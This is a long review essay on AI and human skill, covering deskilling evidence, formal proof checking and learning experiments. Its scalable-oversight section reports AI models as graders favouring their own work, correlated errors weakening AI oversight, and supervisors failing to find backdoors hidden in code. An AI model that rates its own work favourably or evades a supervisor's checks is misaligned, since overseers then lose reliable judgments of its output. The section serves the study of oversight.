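The model also describes organisations rather than schools. An employer decides how much of its staff's existing skill to preserve, whereas a fifteen-year-old has little skill to preserve. Nor does the model require people to keep doing routine work by hand, since simulations or designed exercises count equally if they maintain the ability to detect errors. Schools do face the same delay, though. Skill takes a long time to build, so somebody has to decide to build it before anyone knows whether it will be needed.

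The second premise is that competence matters more as AI improves, but the model supports a narrower claim. Skill becomes scarcer, and its absence does more damage when the AI fails, though an hour of human checking is worth less than before while the AI works.

### Colonoscopy after the AI arrives

The closest thing to a field test comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. Newer equipment includes AI that marks suspected growths on the screen. Four centres in Poland introduced such a system in late 2021 but continued to do some examinations without it. Budzyń et al. (2025) compared the examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after.

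Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, reviews the study of 19 doctors, who had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had 28 years of experience on average. Before they started using AI, they found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients. Afterwards, in examinations without AI, they found one in 22.4%. *Augmentation or erosion?* gives the raw counts as 226 of 795 patients before and 145 of 648 after. At the old rate, the doctors would have found adenomas in about 39 more of those 648 patients.

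Because the study was observational, something other than the AI may have caused the fall. For instance, the share of women among the patients dropped from 62% to 55%. Budzyń and co-authors adjusted for this and other differences and still found a decline, but Zhou thinks some confounding probably remains. The study did not report how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which strongly affects what they find. The number of advanced adenomas per examination did not change. In remarks published by The Hospitalist, the researchers said the decline was larger in centres that had started with higher detection rates, which they had not expected.

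Even if the AI caused the decline, the doctors may not have lost any skill. Budzyń and co-authors cite an experiment in which doctors moved their eyes across the screen less when AI was marking growths for them. Doctors who get used to waiting for the marker could keep doing so in examinations without it. That habit might disappear after a few weeks of working without AI, whereas lost knowledge would take much more practice to regain.

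The journal that published the study also printed several replies. In a letter with the same title as the study, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) call the change "skill reallocation". They argue that when a tool reliably takes over part of a job, doctors practise that part less and turn their attention to others, such as inspecting hidden parts of the bowel. In their view, this becomes unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the abilities needed when the AI is absent or misleading. They recommend regular periods of work or simulation with the AI switched off, and separate audits of performance with and without it. So although these critics don't object to delegating to AI as such, they recommend much the same remedy as people who fear deskilling. Budzyń and co-authors, replying to the letters,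 called their own work "hypothesis-generating" and asked for proper trials.

Later results have been more reassuring. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors across 5,013 examinations before AI, with AI, and after its removal. Mori also co-authored the Polish study. The six experienced doctors found a polyp (a growth of any type) of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of examinations before AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% after its removal, which is essentially flat. For the seven less experienced doctors, the rate rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI and fell to 36.3% without it. After adjustment for differences between patients, their first and last rates did not differ significantly.

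The Polish doctors were still using AI on some days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped altogether. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may fade once doctors stop using AI. Their data cannot rule out a loss of skill among beginners, though, because some beginners did very few examinations in the last phase, in one case only 14. Beginners should also improve over a year and a half of work, so a flat score could mean that they learned less than they would have without AI.

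A Japanese study, *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025), comes closer to the Polish situation. One hospital installed AI in half of its examination rooms, and researchers analysed 4,712 matched examinations over three years. Detection in the rooms without AI did not decline, and doctors who had been good at finding adenomas kept improving there. However, the study covered a single hospital, and three years of extra experience could have masked some loss. Together, the colonoscopy studies leave open whether routine use of AI harms experts. Gan and Gan propose a stronger test, in which teams receive a checker in random order and researchers repeatedly test them without it. The test would need to be large, because in their example 100 faulty and 100 sound cases are too few to detect one period's loss of skill.

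### Pilots and reactor operators

Aviation has dealt with the same problem for longer, and Gan and Gan summarise the research. In simulator tests, pilots who relied on cockpit automation retained their manual control better than the thinking skills needed to fly by hand. This matches a wider finding that people lose unused cognitive skills faster than physical ones, and checking someone else's work relies mostly on cognitive skills. Among 126 randomly selected airline pilots, recent practice predicted performance on a manual approach more strongly than total flying experience did. That study was also observational, so pilots who choose to fly by hand more often may have been better at it to begin with.

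In 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration, citing an increase in manual handling errors, encouraged airlines to build manual flying into normal operations and training. The agency did not measure how often pilots flew by hand, and three years later government auditors found that it was poorly placed to do so.

Other rules make recent practice compulsory. An American airline pilot must have made at least three take-offs and landings in a type of aircraft in the previous 90 days to fly passengers on it. Nuclear reactor operators must work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts in the role every quarter. Those who fall short must complete 40 hours under supervision before returning to normal duty. Reactor operators also take an operating test every year and practise specified emergencies, on a simulator where necessary.

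These rules are working precedents for requiring practice, and the reactor rules also include a test and a way for people who fall behind to return to duty. They are less exact precedents for unaided practice, because a count of landings doesn't show how much of the flight the pilot flew by hand, and a shift at a reactor may consist largely of watching automated systems. The rules also apply to small, highly trained professions in which one mistake can kill many people. They show that regulators can require practice when the stakes are high enough, but not how much practice is enough. Gan and Gan recommend setting the minimum by a target for detecting errors instead of by hours.

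### Who pays for the fallback

The analysis so far assumes that the organisation bears all the harm from its own mistakes. When it bears only part of the harm, it has less reason to keep people skilled. In Gan and Gan's illustration with the middle checker, cutting the organisation's share of the harm from 100% to 30% lowers the skill level it keeps from 2.46 to 0.57. It then catches 23% of errors when the checker first fails, down from 50%. Hospitals, software firms and banks all make mistakes that partly harm other people. Liability law could make them bear more of that harm.

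In *Managing the Human Fallback*, Singh, Ghosh and Dai (2026) model a firm whose worker takes over when the AI fails. The AI can improve in capability, which is how good its output is when it works, or in reliability, which is how often it works. The firm chooses how much of the job to give the worker, who is less productive than the AI. Giving the worker more lowers output now but builds skill that the firm may need later.

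If the worker cannot leave, greater future AI capability does not change how much the firm invests in the worker's skill, because that skill matters only when the AI is down. Greater reliability does reduce the investment, because the firm expects to need the worker less often. In the model, reliability also makes skill harder to keep. With the learning and erosion rates from the paper's numerical example, a worker must be involved in about 57% of the work to avoid losing skill if the AI fails 45% of the time, and in 92% if it fails 5% of the time.

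But workers can leave and take their skills to a competitor. If they care little about what a job teaches them, the firm invests even less. If they care a lot, firms compete by offering jobs that build skills, but they concentrate on the most skilled workers, which doesn't help beginners. The weakest assumption is that a worker who is worse than the AI on average can only lower output while the AI is running. The dermatologists studied by Chanda and colleagues still caught some errors made by an AI assistant that was more accurate than they were. A firm that used people selectively in this way would have more reason to keep them skilled.

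### Junior work as a training ground

Beginners have traditionally paid for their training by doing simple work. In Silicon Continent's *The AI Becker problem*, the economist Luis Garicano describes law firms that bill clients $400 to $600 an hour for a first-year lawyer to review contracts. The fees let the firm recover the cost of training before the lawyer can leave for a rival, but AI can now do much of this work.

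In *Training in the Age of AI*, Garicano and Rayo model two opposing effects of AI on training. AI reduces what a firm earns from a novice's work, but it may also make fully trained experts more productive, which makes training more worthwhile. Rayo described this to Kellogg Insight (2026), a publication of Northwestern University's business school, as a race between the two effects. The outcome depends on the ratio of a fully trained expert's output to that of a novice who knows just enough to outperform the AI. In the model, if this ratio exceeds Euler's number, about 2.72, careers are certain to be at least as profitable as they were before AI. An AI that overtakes more novices without helping experts would lower the ratio.

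The result depends heavily on the assumption that apprentices can neither pay for training up front nor credibly promise to pay later. But students pay for training through tuition fees and loans, and governments pay for much of it. So if firms stop providing practice, schools and universities will probably have to provide more of it, paid for by students and governments.

Much professional knowledge is tacit, meaning that people find it hard to write down and learn it by working with experts. In the model in *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (Ide, 2025), automating entry-level tasks raises output at first but can slow growth later, even if firms hire as many beginners as before, because it can move beginners away from the best experts. The model assumes that people can pass on tacit knowledge only through workplace contact. The loss is smaller if teachers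 can convey more of it in class. The argument has little force in subjects such as algebra, where textbooks already contain the methods.

### Knowledge collapse

The model in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) extends the argument to society as a whole. It distinguishes general knowledge, such as how financial markets work, from knowledge of a particular situation, such as one investor's tolerance for risk. A good decision needs both. When people work something out for themselves, they learn about their own case and add a little to the general knowledge everyone shares, but they ignore this benefit to others when deciding how hard to try.

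An AI that gives good advice on individual cases removes much of the reason to make the effort to learn. Each person is better off at first, but the shared stock of general knowledge shrinks as old knowledge goes out of date and nobody replaces it. If a tenth of the stock became obsolete every year and people halved the effort that used to replace it, the stock would fall towards half its old level. But effort is less useful when there is less general knowledge to combine it with, so people would cut back again. If they cut back sharply enough and the AI is accurate enough, the stock falls to zero, and advice about particular cases becomes useless because nobody can interpret it. Acemoglu and colleagues call this knowledge collapse. In their model, moderately accurate AI can make society better off than very accurate AI.

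This gives a formal mechanism for Russell's worry that learning will seem pointless to each person while everyone depends on it. But the result depends on how sharply people reduce their effort as AI improves, which the paper does not estimate. Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, regard this as the crucial unknown. They add that people may redirect the effort they save to harder problems, which could enlarge the stock instead. The best evidence for the mechanism is that questions on Stack Overflow, a public forum for programmers, fell by about a quarter in the six months after ChatGPT's release. Kallel and El Louadi point out that programmers may be having the same discussions in private.

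The baseline model also assumes that only people produce new general knowledge. This is probably its weakest assumption, since AI already helps scientists make discoveries. Acemoglu and colleagues consider an extension in which AI also generates knowledge, and there the stock can still shrink to a low level but no longer disappears. Robbins points out in *Your LLM needs a grandmother* that the model has no overlapping generations. Each cohort makes its choice alone, with no older people to preserve knowledge and pass it on, and Robbins argues that including them would change the model's results on stability.

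The proposed remedies are drastic and include a temporary moratorium on AI agents, followed by a permanent cap on their accuracy. Compulsory learning would be a milder way to get some of the same effect. *Will AI lead to the collapse of collective knowledge?* (2026), a summary from MIT's Stone Center, which published the paper, notes that where learning is "sticky", as in professions with mandatory training, AI erodes collective knowledge without eliminating it.

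Regular class work without devices would make learning sticky in this sense, since students could not reduce their effort when chatbots became more accurate. But in the model, the public benefits when people discover something or share an answer that others can use, and a student solving a quadratic equation adds nothing to what humanity knows. The benefit to others would come years later, if the student became able to extend that knowledge or notice when an AI had got it wrong. None of these models includes that step.

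## What can people still check when AI outperforms experts?

The case for keeping people skilled depends on a skilled person being able to catch something a machine would miss. AI now solves problems that experts could not, and software can check some of its solutions more thoroughly than any person could. If this spreads to most kinds of work, schools that train students to catch AI's errors will be preparing them for a job that no longer exists.

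In mathematics this objection is already largely true. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, runs Xena, a project to teach mathematicians to use proof-checking software. He writes on its blog, in *To grieve, or not to grieve?* (2026), that language models are solving hard problems that humans could not. Howlett writes in *25 winners of math's 'Nobel Prize' decry the AI invasion* that in early September 2026 AI solved one of the biggest open problems in the subject.

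### What a proof assistant checks

A proof assistant is a program that checks proofs written in a formal language. Lean, the one most mathematicians use, is also a programming language (Taylor, 2026, *Lean for the working mathematician*).

To prove that the sum of two even numbers is even, a mathematician working on paper writes the numbers as 2k and 2m and notes that 2k + 2m = 2(k + m). A Lean proof has to supply the number k + m and name the rule that makes the equation true. A small part of Lean called the kernel then confirms that the rule gives that equation. If the proof offered k × m instead, the kernel would reject it. Long proofs consist of many such steps and build on theorems that Lean has already checked, including many in a shared library called Mathlib.

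*Lean*, a set of MIT lecture notes by Freer and Subramanian (2026), describes the design of the Lean proof assistant as a small trusted kernel that checks untrusted proofs. This makes checking a proof something like checking a sudoku, and it doesn't matter whether a person or an AI wrote the proof, or how badly. Kempe's faulty map-colouring proof would have failed in Lean at the double swap of colours, because he had no valid reason for that step.

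When AI outperforms experts, software can still check its work. In *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Chaudhuri, 2026), an AI agent wrote a proof, the proof checker Lean tested it, and the agent tried again if it failed. The best agent solved 9 of 353 open problems from a list associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, for a few hundred dollars per problem. A simple agent that only alternated between writing and testing solved the same nine, but cost more on the hardest ones. These results date from May 2026, and AI has since done far more.

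### Fermat, finite groups and 722 manuscripts

Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles's 1995 proof was 129 pages long, and experts needed months to verify it. On 4 September 2026, the AI company Anthropic released the first complete computer-checked proof of the theorem. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026), its model Claude wrote the proof largely autonomously in 11 days, proving 29,500 intermediate theorems.

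Buzzard had a £1 million, five-year grant to formalise a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. He ran Anthropic's 13.4-million-line formal proof through Lean, and it passed. In Xena's *FLT* (2026), he says he had already been 99.9% sure that the theorem was proved, and he thinks the formal version adds essentially nothing to mathematics. He was still excited, because machines might soon check new research as it appears and expose papers that rely on results "known to the experts" that nobody has properly proved.

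Axiom Math, a company that builds AI for mathematics, worked on a much longer proof, that of the theorem classifying the finite simple groups. A group is a collection of transformations that can be combined and undone, such as the 24 rotations that leave a cube looking the same. Finite simple groups are the building blocks of all finite groups, and the theorem lists them all. About 100 mathematicians wrote the original proof, which covers roughly 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) reports that staff directing dozens of AI agents translated the proof into 43.1 million lines of Lean in 24 days.

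The translation exposed errors in the published arguments. Most were typographical mistakes, wrong table entries or missing conditions, but Axiom counted 34 noteworthy departures from the published record, or about one for every 440 pages. The most substantial concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem, a key step in the classification. The published proof was wrong but the theorem is true (Cook, 2026, *The Unbalanced Group Theorem*), and the Axiom team proved it another way. This supports the objection, because a proof checker exposed in weeks an error in a proof that mathematicians had relied on for decades.

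OpenAI's release of 6 October 2026 tested the idea on new results. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that the manuscripts covered 372 problems and that the company withdrew three within 24 hours. About 45% of the papers came with some Lean code, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). The three withdrawn papers had none, and they contained a sign error, which is the kind of mistake Lean catches. Three papers are not much evidence, though, and some of the others without code may contain errors that nobody has found yet.

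A human reader now adds almost nothing to Lean's check of whether a formal proof follows from its assumptions. But Lean's kernel has had a soundness bug, meaning a flaw that could let a false statement pass, and there may be others.

### Does the formal statement match what people meant?

Lean can check that a proof establishes a statement, but not that the statement is the one people had in mind. The Xena post on proofs checked in Lean gives an example that defines "Fermat's Last Theorem" as the claim that for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n at least 3, aⁿ + bⁿ is not equal to cⁿ. The statement looks right but is false, because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and if a, b and c are all 0, both sides are 0.

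Lean accepts this as a properly written statement, but no proof of it would pass, so someone would eventually notice the mistake. The opposite mistake is worse, because a statement weaker than its author intended may have a valid proof. Suppose a company asks an AI for a program that sorts a list of names, together with a formal proof that the program works. If the statement being proved only requires the output to be in alphabetical order, a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it. A reader can notice this without being able to write the program, but only by thinking about what sorting a list is supposed to do.

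The statement of the classification theorem is much harder to read. Its file draws on more than 250,000 lines of AI-generated code. About 5,600 of those lines hold the definitions that matter, including those of the sporadic groups, the 26 exceptions that fit into no family. Buzzard writes that he has not met anyone who claims to have checked those definitions carefully. He thinks the fact that Axiom's code proves the statement is by far the strongest evidence that it is correct.

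That evidence rules out some mistakes better than others. The theorem says that every finite simple group is on the list. If a faulty definition left a group off, the theorem would be false and no proof would pass. But a definition that was too loose and added extra groups would make the theorem easier to prove, so a successful proof would not reveal the mistake. A person who knows the groups would have to read the definitions, although 5,600 lines is far less to read than 43.1 million.

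Of the 290 theorems in OpenAI's release that came with Lean code, about 38 had code that did not state the main theorem of the paper. One paper proves a conjecture in algebra that had been open since 1960, but its code proves only a corollary. OpenAI had not claimed otherwise, but a reader who knew only that the paper "came with Lean code" could easily assume that the code proved the conjecture. Spotting the difference takes someone who can read both the paper and the code.

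AI can help with this job too, by writing a fresh version of the statement from a textbook. Lean could then check that the two versions are equivalent, which would catch any mistake they did not share. This works less well for new research, which has no textbook version to start from. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, 2026), seven specialists welcome large-scale formalisation but warn that doing it badly would probably cause lasting damage. A library of definitions that no person had read could do such damage.

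### Understanding as the goal

A correct answer to the right question may still teach people very little. In September 2026, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, published a declaration that Tao (2026) posted as *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accept that AI can solve major problems, but they object to AI companies using famous problems as a benchmark, because solving problems is only "a tool and proxy" for understanding.

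The medallists' reasoning resembles the argument about homework. Solving a famous problem used to be a good measure of progress because it required new ideas, which other mathematicians would then discuss and simplify until students could learn them from a textbook. AI can produce the solution without that process, just as it can complete a homework sheet without the student understanding it. The medallists themselves connect this to teaching. They often suggest problems to students to develop their skills, and they say that years of training also teach people to ask new questions.

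Buzzard's Xena post on grief recounts an example from Peter Scholze, one of the signatories. Elliptic curves are a type of equation, and a curve's rank roughly measures how plentiful its fractional solutions are. Two mathematicians who found a curve of rank 29 could explain geometrically where it came from. The newer curves of rank 30 and 31 came only as equations, and Scholze said that "we didn't *learn* anything really". Buzzard is much more optimistic about AI than Scholze, but he also writes that the deepest AI proofs so far come with little clue about where the ideas originated.

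Timothy Gowers, who also has a Fields Medal, argues in *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter* (Gowers, 2026) that mathematicians fall along a spectrum. Some solve problems to gain understanding, while others see understanding as a means of solving problems. He has long thought this variety is healthy, and he does not want to tell a large part of the profession that its temperament is wrong.

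Gowers does agree that people learn from problems they fail to solve. At about 11 he tried to prove Fermat's Last Theorem and began by looking at the gaps between cubes. The cubes 1, 8, 27, 64 and 125 have gaps of 7, 19, 37 and 61. The gaps between those are 12, 18 and 24, and the gaps between those are always 6. He found that repeatedly taking the gaps between nth powers always leads to a constant, and when teachers later covered the topic he understood it much better than he otherwise would have. If an AI had given him a proof of the theorem, he would have missed the work he learned from. This is one mathematician's memory of an exceptional childhood, so it illustrates the idea but doesn't show that it works for most students.

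Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind disagrees more sharply. In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026), he accepts that understanding is the true value of mathematics but argues that it has always been partial, since mathematicians routinely use theorems they do not fully understand. Formally verified AI proofs, he says, give them more to build on. He compares the loss of difficult problems to the arrival of GPS, after which nobody needed expertise to find their position. The other respondent, M. Levent Doğan, shares the medallists' view of understanding but points out that universities and journals have spent decades rewarding the number of results. He also doubts that AI's strengths will stop at proving theorems.

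Nguyen's comparison works best for results that people only need to use. An engineer can use a verified theorem much as a sailor uses a position from a satellite receiver. The comparison works less well for deciding what to investigate next, or what a result implies for a problem outside mathematics. If Doğan is right, AI will get better at those things too, and the medallists' statement does not show that it can't. The medallists' strongest argument, like Russell's about civilisation, is that human understanding is worth having for its own sake. This argument does not depend on AI's limits, and it is a reason to educate people but not a reason to expect that they will catch errors.

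### Work with no formal check

Most work can't be checked the way Lean checks a proof. No formal checker can certify that a market analysis found the important trend or that a research report answered the right question. People still have to read and judge such work, unless other AI systems can.

In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), the research group Epoch AI gave six recent models tasks from its own work and graded the results by hand. No model met Epoch's standard for its own employees on any task, although two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. On the research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. The two roughly tie on Epoch's index of automated benchmarks,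 so the human graders found a large difference that the benchmarks did not show.

The models also preferred their own output to better human work. An organisation that replaced Epoch AI's graders with these models could have chosen the worse work and reported that quality had improved. Epoch AI tested one set of tasks from one small organisation, and models change every few weeks, but models may still prefer their own style of work as they improve.

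Using a different model as the grader helps only if the two models make different mistakes. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel et al., 2025) found that AI judges favour models whose mistakes resemble their own, and that mistakes grow more alike as models become more capable. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim et al., 2025) found that on one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Two models picking at random among three wrong options would agree a third of the time.

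A second AI can be a much weaker check than it looks if it makes the same mistakes as the first. Suppose an AI makes 100 errors and a second AI catches 90% of the errors it doesn't share. If it shares none, 10 errors remain. If it shares the misconception behind half of them, it misses all 50 of those and 5 of the others, so 55 remain. A person who then catches only one in five of the remaining errors removes 2 in the first case and 11 in the second. Gan and Gan's model relies on the same idea, that a source adds evidence only if it doesn't duplicate another.

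A person can be less accurate than the AI and still be useful if they make different mistakes. People lose much of that advantage when they see the AI's answer before forming their own, as many participants in the experiments with chatbots and medical aids did. AI monitors do not remove the need for a different kind of checker, because they have missed poor work by a model.

### Helping a weaker judge supervise a stronger system

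Researchers who expect AI to outperform its supervisors have for years studied scalable oversight, or methods that let a weaker judge supervise a stronger system. Gaube and colleagues observe that catching errors depends partly on how detectable they are and partly on the overseer's ability. Scalable oversight mostly tries to make errors easier to detect, so that the overseer needs less ability.

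One method is debate, which Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in *AI Safety via Debate* (2018). Two AI systems argue for different answers in front of a judge who knows less than either, and each has a reason to expose the other's mistakes. Irving and his colleagues hoped that refuting a lie would be easier than defending one. In a debate over Kempe's proof, for instance, the system arguing against it would point to the double swap of colours. The judge would then have to examine only that step, which still takes some mathematics but much less than finding the gap unaided.

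In another method, an AI writes a critique of some work and a person uses it to judge the work. McAleese and colleagues tested this on code in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024). The AI critics caught more bugs than human contractors paid to review the code, but they also reported bugs that did not exist. Contractors working with the critics caught about as many bugs as the critics alone and made fewer false reports, so their main contribution was to reject the critics' mistaken objections.

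How much debate helps a judge depends heavily on what the judge lacks. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan et al., 2024) tested judges on questions about a text that only the AI debaters could read. Human judges were right 88% of the time after a debate, compared with 60% without one. These judges lacked information, which the debaters could supply by quoting the text. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton et al., 2024) used weaker AI models as judges and added tasks in mathematics, coding and logic, where the judge could see everything but was less able to reason about it. On those tasks, the advantage of debate over letting the judge answer alone was mixed.

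In *Confirmation bias: A challenge for scalable oversight* (2025), Recchia and colleagues asked people to assess answers from an AI that they knew was usually but not always right. The methods tested gave no overall advantage, although in one study people were better at judging the AI's wrong answers when they saw arguments for both sides. In the other study, people who researched a question online became more confident in the AI's answer even when it was wrong. The team also reanalysed an earlier, more encouraging experiment and concluded that its human judges had probably done well partly because they knew things the model did not, an advantage the team expects to shrink as models improve.

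The judge's own knowledge matters, which supports the case for human skill. But if it matters mainly where it exceeds the AI's, ordinary schooling will supply less and less of the knowledge that helps. Alternatively, a judge may need only enough knowledge to follow a good objection, which schools could supply for much longer. The experiments do not show which of these is true.

The method may still fail when the gap in ability is wide. In *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (2025), Engels and colleagues had AI models of different strengths play games in which one tried to supervise another. They estimated how often supervision would succeed if the stronger side led by 400 points on a chess-style rating, a gap at which the weaker player in chess would expect to score about 9%. The estimated success rate was about 52% in debates, but only about 10% in finding a back door hidden in code. The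 supervisors in these games were AI models, not people, and all of these experiments used models much weaker than those of late 2026.

### Where human competence still adds something

The evidence supports a rough sorting of tasks.

| Task | Does human competence add anything? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Checking each step of a formal proof | Almost nothing | Lean does it more reliably |
| Confirming an answer that has a quick, complete test | Almost nothing | Software can run the test every time |
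| Checking that a formal statement or specification says what people meant | Yes | The proof can succeed when the statement is wrong |
| Choosing which questions matter | Yes | The choice depends partly on what people want |
| Grading open-ended research | Yes, in late 2026 | Epoch's graders found differences that benchmarks missed, and models favoured their own work |
| Reviewing an AI that beats the reviewer on average | Nobody knows in general | Dermatologists caught some of an assistant's errors but lost more by rejecting its correct answers |
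| Judging a long argument or design by a much stronger AI | Nobody knows | Debate and critiques help in some experiments and not in others |

What people can check will change. Grading research could soon become another task where people add almost nothing, and more fields may find ways to state their problems formally, as parts of software engineering already have. Reading specifications would then make up more of the human work.

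The third premise, that people can still add something when AI outperforms experts, is true for some tasks, but it supports device-free lessons for everyone less than it first appears to. Checking the definitions behind the classification theorem is a job for a few specialists in group theory, and a society could train those few and let everyone else rely on them, as it does with reactor operators. The best reply is that nobody can tell which fifteen-year-olds will become the specialists, and people who never learned any algebra are unlikely to be among them. Anyone who asks an AI to write a contract or a program also has to notice when the result matches the request but not its purpose. How much unaided practice that takes is uncertain, but it is probably less than learning to do the work by hand.

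## Does learning with AI leave people less able to work without it?

The fourth premise of the case for device-free work is that people who learn with AI freely available build less unaided competence. This might be false, since a student with a patient, well-informed AI tutor could learn more than a student alone with a textbook. In that case, schools might not need to remove AI to build unaided competence, even if it is worth having.

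To answer this question, researchers have to test people without the AI. A score earned with a chatbot open reflects the combined work of the student and the chatbot, and the student may have done most of it or none. Psychologists distinguish performance, which is how well someone does during practice, from learning, which lasts after the conditions change. As Fan explains in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026), the two can move in opposite directions, because practice that feels hard often teaches more than practice that goes smoothly.

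### Practice with a chatbot, then a test without one

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known experiment, which took place at a large Turkish high school in autumn 2023. The researchers randomly assigned about fifty mathematics classes, with nearly a thousand students, to three kinds of practice. Four 90-minute sessions covered about 15% of the term's mathematics. In each session, a teacher reviewed a topic at the board, the students practised, and then they took a closed-book exam with problems much like the ones they had practised. Both the practice and the exam counted towards their grades.

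The groups differed only in the practice period. The control classes had their books and notes but no devices, so the experiment compared AI with something close to the lesson that advocates of device-free work want. A second group had laptops with a plain chatbot running on GPT-4. The third group's chatbot used the same model, but its prompt included the correct solutions, common student mistakes, and an instruction to give hints without revealing the answer. In the table, each chatbot group's score is the control group's average plus the estimated effect of that chatbot.

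| Practice condition | Practice score | Exam score, without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Books and notes only | 28.4% | 32.1% |
| Plain chatbot | 42.1% | 26.7% |
| Hint-giving tutor | 64.5% | 31.7% |

In relative terms, the plain chatbot raised practice scores by 48% and lowered exam scores by 17%. The exam loss was 5.4 percentage points, though the published standard error is compatible with a loss of about 1 to 10 points. The tutor raised practice scores by 127%, but its users' exam scores were about the same as the control group's.

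Students who used the hint-giving tutor more than doubled their practice scores but did no better on the exam than students with a textbook. *On-Premises Multi-Course RAG Tutoring for Business Education* (2026) warns against reading this as a gain in unaided learning, because the safeguards only reduced the harm.

When the researchers sent the plain chatbot the students' most common message, "What is the answer?", it answered correctly only 51% of the time. Bastani and colleagues nevertheless concluded that students did worse on the exam mainly because they had used the chatbot as a crutch, not because its errors had misled them. When the chatbot tended to make logical errors on a practice problem, students did much worse on that problem but hardly any worse on the matching exam problem.

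GPT-4 is now an old model, and a current one would rarely get a school problem wrong, but better answers would not remove a harm that comes from copying them. The students with the plain chatbot did not realize they had learned less, and those with the tutor thought they had done better on the exam than they had.

Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, found a similar effect with a newer model, GPT-5, over a much shorter time. They ran three experiments with 1,222 American adults recruited online. In the largest, 667 people solved fraction problems such as (7/8 − 1/2) × 5/6. After a short pretest, about half worked through 11 problems with GPT-5, which already had every solution, in a sidebar. The rest worked alone. The researchers then removed the AI without warning and gave everyone three more problems. The people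 who had used AI solved 71% of them, and the others solved 77%.

The gap was wider in a smaller experiment on reading comprehension, where people who had used AI answered 76% of the final questions correctly, compared with 89% for the control group. They also skipped 8% of the questions, compared with 1%. Liu and colleagues take the skipping as a sign that AI makes people less persistent, but in the large fractions experiment the difference in skipping (10% compared with 7%) could easily have arisen by chance.

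The first experiment produced the biggest gap in fractions, 57% against 74%, but the researchers point out a flaw. They excluded anyone who solved fewer than 3 of the 12 practice problems. This rule and an attention check removed 26% of the control group but only 3% of the AI group, because people who were bad at fractions could pass using the AI's answers. The remaining control group was probably better at fractions to begin with than the AI group. The later experiments used a pretest instead.

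These experiments probably measured effort and warm-up more than learning, because adults do not forget fractions in 15 minutes. The participants also had no financial reason to answer correctly, and took the test immediately after losing access to the AI. Liu and colleagues say they cannot tell whether the effect would last for hours or days.

### What programmers missed

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) recruited 52 software developers who used the programming language Python every week but had never used Trio, a Python library for programs that handle several operations at once. The developers had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, and could use instructions and web search. Half also had an assistant running on GPT-4o that could write the whole solution. All of them then took a quiz without AI on the ideas they had just used.

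The AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the other group 67%, according to Anthropic, whose fellowship programme supported the work. The 17% drop that the paper reports is therefore in percentage points, and the AI group's average was about a quarter lower than the other group's. The paper also gives the difference as 4.15 points out of 27, which is closer to 15 percentage points, so the exact figure is a little unclear.

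The gap had a Cohen's d of 0.738, meaning the difference between the two averages was 0.738 times the typical spread of the scores. If scores follow a bell curve, the average developer without AI would have scored higher than about 77% of the AI group. With only 52 people in the study, the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2 to 1.3.

The AI group finished about two minutes sooner on average, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. The biggest gap in quiz scores was on debugging, which means finding and explaining errors in code. The developers without AI had encountered a median of three errors while working, compared with one for the AI group, and they had to understand how Trio works to resolve some of these errors. This is the most direct evidence in the literature for the safety argument, because overseeing AI-written code requires skills close to debugging.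 But the breakdown by question type was exploratory, and a larger study should check it.

Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted the AI users by how they worked.

| How they used the AI | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write the code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
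| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| Had it write everything | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Began with questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Had it fix or check their code repeatedly | 4 | 31 min | 24% |

The best AI users scored at least as well as people without AI, and the worst scored far below them. But the groups are tiny, and the developers chose their own approach, so the two people at the top may have just been more curious.

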